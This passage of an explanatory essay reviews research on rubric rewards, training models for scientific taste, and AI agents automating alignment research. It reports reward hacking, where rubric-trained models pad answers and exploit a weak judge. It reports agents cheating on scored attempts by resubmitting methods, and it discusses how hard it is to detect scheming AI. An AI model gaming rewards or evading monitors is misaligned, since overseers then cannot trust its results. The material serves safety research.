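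The success came so late because, as in Epoch's trial, meeting most of the requirements wasn't enough. If the 14 requirements are independent and the chance of meeting each one rises from 70 to 90 to 98 percent, the chance of meeting them all rises from under 1 percent to 23 and then 75 percent. Someone who asks a model for a research plan once a year and throws it away each time could miss the same kind of progress. But the experiment doesn't show that this is happening with research plans, because reproducing a published study is a checkable task and the later models may have seen other people's code for it.

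### Training on rubrics

When no procedure can check an answer, developers can use a rubric to score it during training. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a model answer each medical or scientific question 16 times. A model judge scored the answers, and training shifted the model toward the higher-scoring ones. In the simplest version, the reward is the total weight of the criteria an answer meets divided by the total weight of all the criteria, much as in HealthBench. Essential criteria have a weight of 1, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. In another version, which did better overall, the judge reads the rubric and gives the answer a single score from 1 to 10.

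To find out how much the rubrics help, Gunjal and colleagues trained the same small model, Qwen2.5-7B, in several ways. They tested the results on 1,000 HealthBench conversations that they had kept out of the training:

| What the judge had during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Only the question and the answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
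| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |

The model trained with the best rubrics scored 12 points higher than the model whose judge had no help. But a reference answer alone added 7.8 points, so turning it into a rubric added only another 4.2. The paper's headline result, a relative gain of up to 31 percent on HealthBench, also compares rubrics written from reference answers with a judge that had no reference. HealthBench scores answers with rubrics, so a model trained on rubrics may have learned to satisfy rubrics as well as to give better advice. The gain on a multiple-choice science test was smaller, up to 7 percent.

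In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) looked for that problem in a model they trained on medical questions with rubric rewards. Three leading AI models compared its answers from before and after training. They preferred the later answers on 85.8 percent of questions when they were given the rubric, but preferred the earlier answers on 78.4 percent when they were not. On a seven-point scale, the later answers scored about one point higher for completeness but almost three points lower for conciseness. They also scored lower for factual correctness and relevance.

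The likely cause is that about 90 percent of the weight in these rubrics rewarded an answer for including something. It is easy to list facts that an answer should mention but hard to list all the ways it could mislead or ramble. The judges were AI models too, so their preference for the untrained model doesn't prove that it gave better advice. But the same judges reached opposite verdicts depending on whether they saw the rubric, so a rising rubric score doesn't by itself show that answers are improving.

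That result came from training with an accurate judge. When GPT-4o-mini was the judge, the trained model also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. Of the criteria that GPT-4o-mini newly credited during training on medical questions, all three stronger judges rejected 39 percent by weight at the start and 65 percent by the end. Gunjal and colleagues had used GPT-4o-mini both for training and in their main evaluation, so their scores may partly reflect this exploitation.

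*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out a random selection of the rubric's criteria at each training step, so that a standard phrase doesn't earn points every time. This may discourage answers written to a template, but it can't penalize a fault that no criterion mentions.

In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), machine learning experts preferred a rubric-trained model's research plans to the original model's in 70 percent of comparisons (±5.3 percentage points). When the experts were unanimous, the trained model won 31 times and lost twice. Training on rubrics can therefore produce work that experts prefer, but these comparisons did not measure whether the plans would have led to better research.

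Developers can also train the judge. For *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, researchers trained a mid-sized open model on a few hundred of LMCA's expert ratings. The training closed about half the model's gap to Claude Opus 4.8 on critiques it hadn't seen. The share of worthless AI-written critiques that it scored at least 0.9 out of 1 fell from 29 percent to zero. The improvement persisted when the researchers reworded the critiques, so the model hadn't just learned to recognize a style. But they expect that a model trained to get high scores from this judge would find many ways to exploit its weaknesses.

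### Taste from journals and citations

Journals have long recorded editors' judgments. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, used these records to train models in eight fields. They reduced each published article to a pitch with its research question and theory, and the model had to predict which of four journal tiers the article had appeared in. Random guessing would be right 25 percent of the time.

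In management, the best trained model was right on 59.2 percent of 120 pitches, and 11 leading general-purpose models averaged 31.1 percent. A majority vote of editors and editorial board members was right on 41.6 percent of the pitches where the vote wasn't tied. The trained models' best results in the other fields ranged from 55.0 percent in public administration to 85.5 percent in psychology.

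Much of this advantage may come from learning where the boundaries between tiers lie. The editors' agreement on exact tiers was close to chance, with a kappa of 0.047, but they agreed moderately on which pitches were better. Training raised GPT-4.1's accuracy at choosing the better of two pitches from 76.0 to 84.3 percent, a much smaller gain than the four-tier scores suggest. Gong and colleagues doubt that superficial cues explain the results, because untrained models did little better than chance. But models could learn during training which topics and phrases go with which journals, so the untrained models' scores don't rule out such cues.

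Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, used citations instead. They assembled about 720,000 pairs of papers from the same field and period, one cited far more than the other, and trained models to pick the more cited paper from the titles and abstracts. Training raised their best model's accuracy from 69.7 to 82.7 percent. The model did about as well on papers from 2025, after the training period, and it also predicted which conference submissions reviewers had scored higher. Training still helped when both papers were linked to the same researcher, so the models weren't relying only on researchers' fame. But GPT-5.4 scored 81.6 percent without this training.

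Tong and colleagues then used a trained judge as the reward for a model that proposes research ideas. Nobody carried out the proposed research, but three other AI models preferred the model's ideas to those of its untrained version 81.5 percent of the time. With an untrained judge as the reward, the figure was still 73.0 percent, so the citation data account for only a small part of the improvement.

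The journal and citation datasets contain only work that somebody finished and made public, but a researcher choosing a project also has to avoid ideas that would come to nothing. Papers on popular subjects get more citations, and a paper that is ahead of its time can take years to be cited. Journals may favor cautious work over novel work, and a model trained on their decisions may do the same. Standards also change. A model that Gong and colleagues trained on articles from 2015 to 2020 overestimated the number of exceptional pitches among recent ones by about 50 percent.

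### Automated safety researchers

AI safety researchers also have to judge which projects are worth pursuing, but some of their problems have benchmarks. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested whether AI agents could do that part of the work at Anthropic. They chose ten failures, including deception, flattery and complying with prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards. For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours inventing ways to train the failure out of a small open model. The agents could share results and try a new method after each one was scored.

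The score combined three to five benchmarks. For each one, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A method that raises one benchmark from 0.6 to 0.8 and another from 0.5 to 0.6 closes 0.5 of the first benchmark's gap to a score of 1 and 0.2 of the second's. The agents had to maximize the geometric mean of these fractions, here √(0.5 × 0.2), or about 0.32. If the second benchmark hadn't improved, the result would have been zero, so an agent couldn't succeed by improving only one benchmark. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

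The agents made progress on all ten failures. For each one, the leading method also improved the model's score on another benchmark the agents never saw. The methods chosen for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times as large and nearly always reduced the failure in longer simulated conversations.

For comparison, 28 safety researchers spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea every time, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the researchers submitted 30 ideas without seeing any results, while the agents' best method came from about 150 attempts. If the human ideas and the agents' methods were equally good on average and equally varied, the best of 150 would still beat the best of four or five about 97 percent of the time. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. The result is better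 evidence that agents can try many ideas quickly than that their individual ideas are better. But starting the agents from human ideas made no clear difference, so at least on these problems they didn't seem to need a researcher's guidance.

A monitoring system found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. In most of these cases, an agent resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from the detected cheating, but they note that these agents weren't trying hard to escape detection.

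### When nobody can see the errors

The agents could use benchmarks to check whether a method worked. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that much of safety research has nothing comparable. They are mainly concerned with tasks that lack clear criteria and that people also make systematic errors in judging. Recognizing a bus in a photograph has no precise criteria either, but people do it reliably. It is much harder to decide what a test of honesty implies about an AI more capable than any before it, and a developer can't safely settle the question by releasing the AI to see what happens. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* makes the same point about superintelligence.

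Bowkis and colleagues warn that combining evidence into an estimate of whether the next AI is safe can go wrong even if every study is sound. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a new AI is scheming, meaning that it secretly pursues a goal of its own. Ten studies each test for this. A harmless AI always passes, and a scheming one passes each test 20 percent of the time. If the tests are independent and the AI passes all ten, the chance that it is scheming falls to about one in 88 million. But suppose all the tests rest on one assumption about how a scheming AI behaves, and there is a 5 percent chance that the assumption is false, in which case a scheming AI passes every test. After ten passes, the chance that the AI is scheming is then about one in 180, and more studies that share the assumption will hardly reduce it.

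Human researchers make such mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect them to be harder to find in research done by AI, partly because training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the others. Agents that are copies of one model may also share blind spots and make mistakes that no reviewer thinks to look for. For example, an agent might reveal to the AI being tested that it is in a test by naming a file "scheming_test.py". Later work exposes errors like these in most sciences, but in safety research the first sign of one could be a dangerous AI already in use.

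Two remedies have been proposed, both unproven. Developers could train agents on similar tasks that people can judge and hope that the skill carries over, but to check whether it did, people would have to judge the hard tasks, which was the original problem. Or developers could divide a hard question into easier ones, as in debate. Some of the smaller questions will still need judgment, and existing methods don't solve the problem of combining answers that may all be wrong for the same reason.

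### Two readings of the agents' success

A hopeful reader can point out that the ten failures are real problems and that the improvements carried over to tests the agents hadn't seen. If agents can do this work for about $4 an hour, the price Chen and colleagues give, researchers will have more time for questions that need judgment and can make some of them measurable by building new benchmarks. The approach may also work on larger models. In an early trial, Claude Sonnet 5 retrained an unfinished version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 to a safety score of 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the released model. But the agent was optimizing that score, so the trial is weaker evidence than the tests on unseen benchmarks.

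A more worried reading is that the agents succeeded because people had already done the part that concerns Bowkis and colleagues. People chose the ten failures, decided which benchmarks represented them and kept one benchmark hidden as a check. Nobody can build a benchmark for a failure they haven't thought of, and better scores on the known failures could make developers more confident without making the AI much safer. Faster progress on the measurable part would then make the final judgment harder, because reviewers would have more evidence to weigh and less time for each piece.

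Chen and colleagues accept most of this. They limit their conclusion to failures researchers can already measure and cite Bowkis and colleagues on the rest. Both readings therefore fit the experiment, and the choice between them depends on how much of the danger comes from failures people know how to measure. The worried reading seems stronger for AI systems much more capable than today's, because people have the least experience of how those might fail.

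Bowkis and colleagues suggest an experiment in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team tries to find them with the help of other agents. If the second team missed many errors, that would be a strong reason not to rely on such reviewers for real safety research. Finding nearly all of them would be encouraging but less conclusive, because errors that an agent hides on request may be easier to find than errors that remain after training on human approval.
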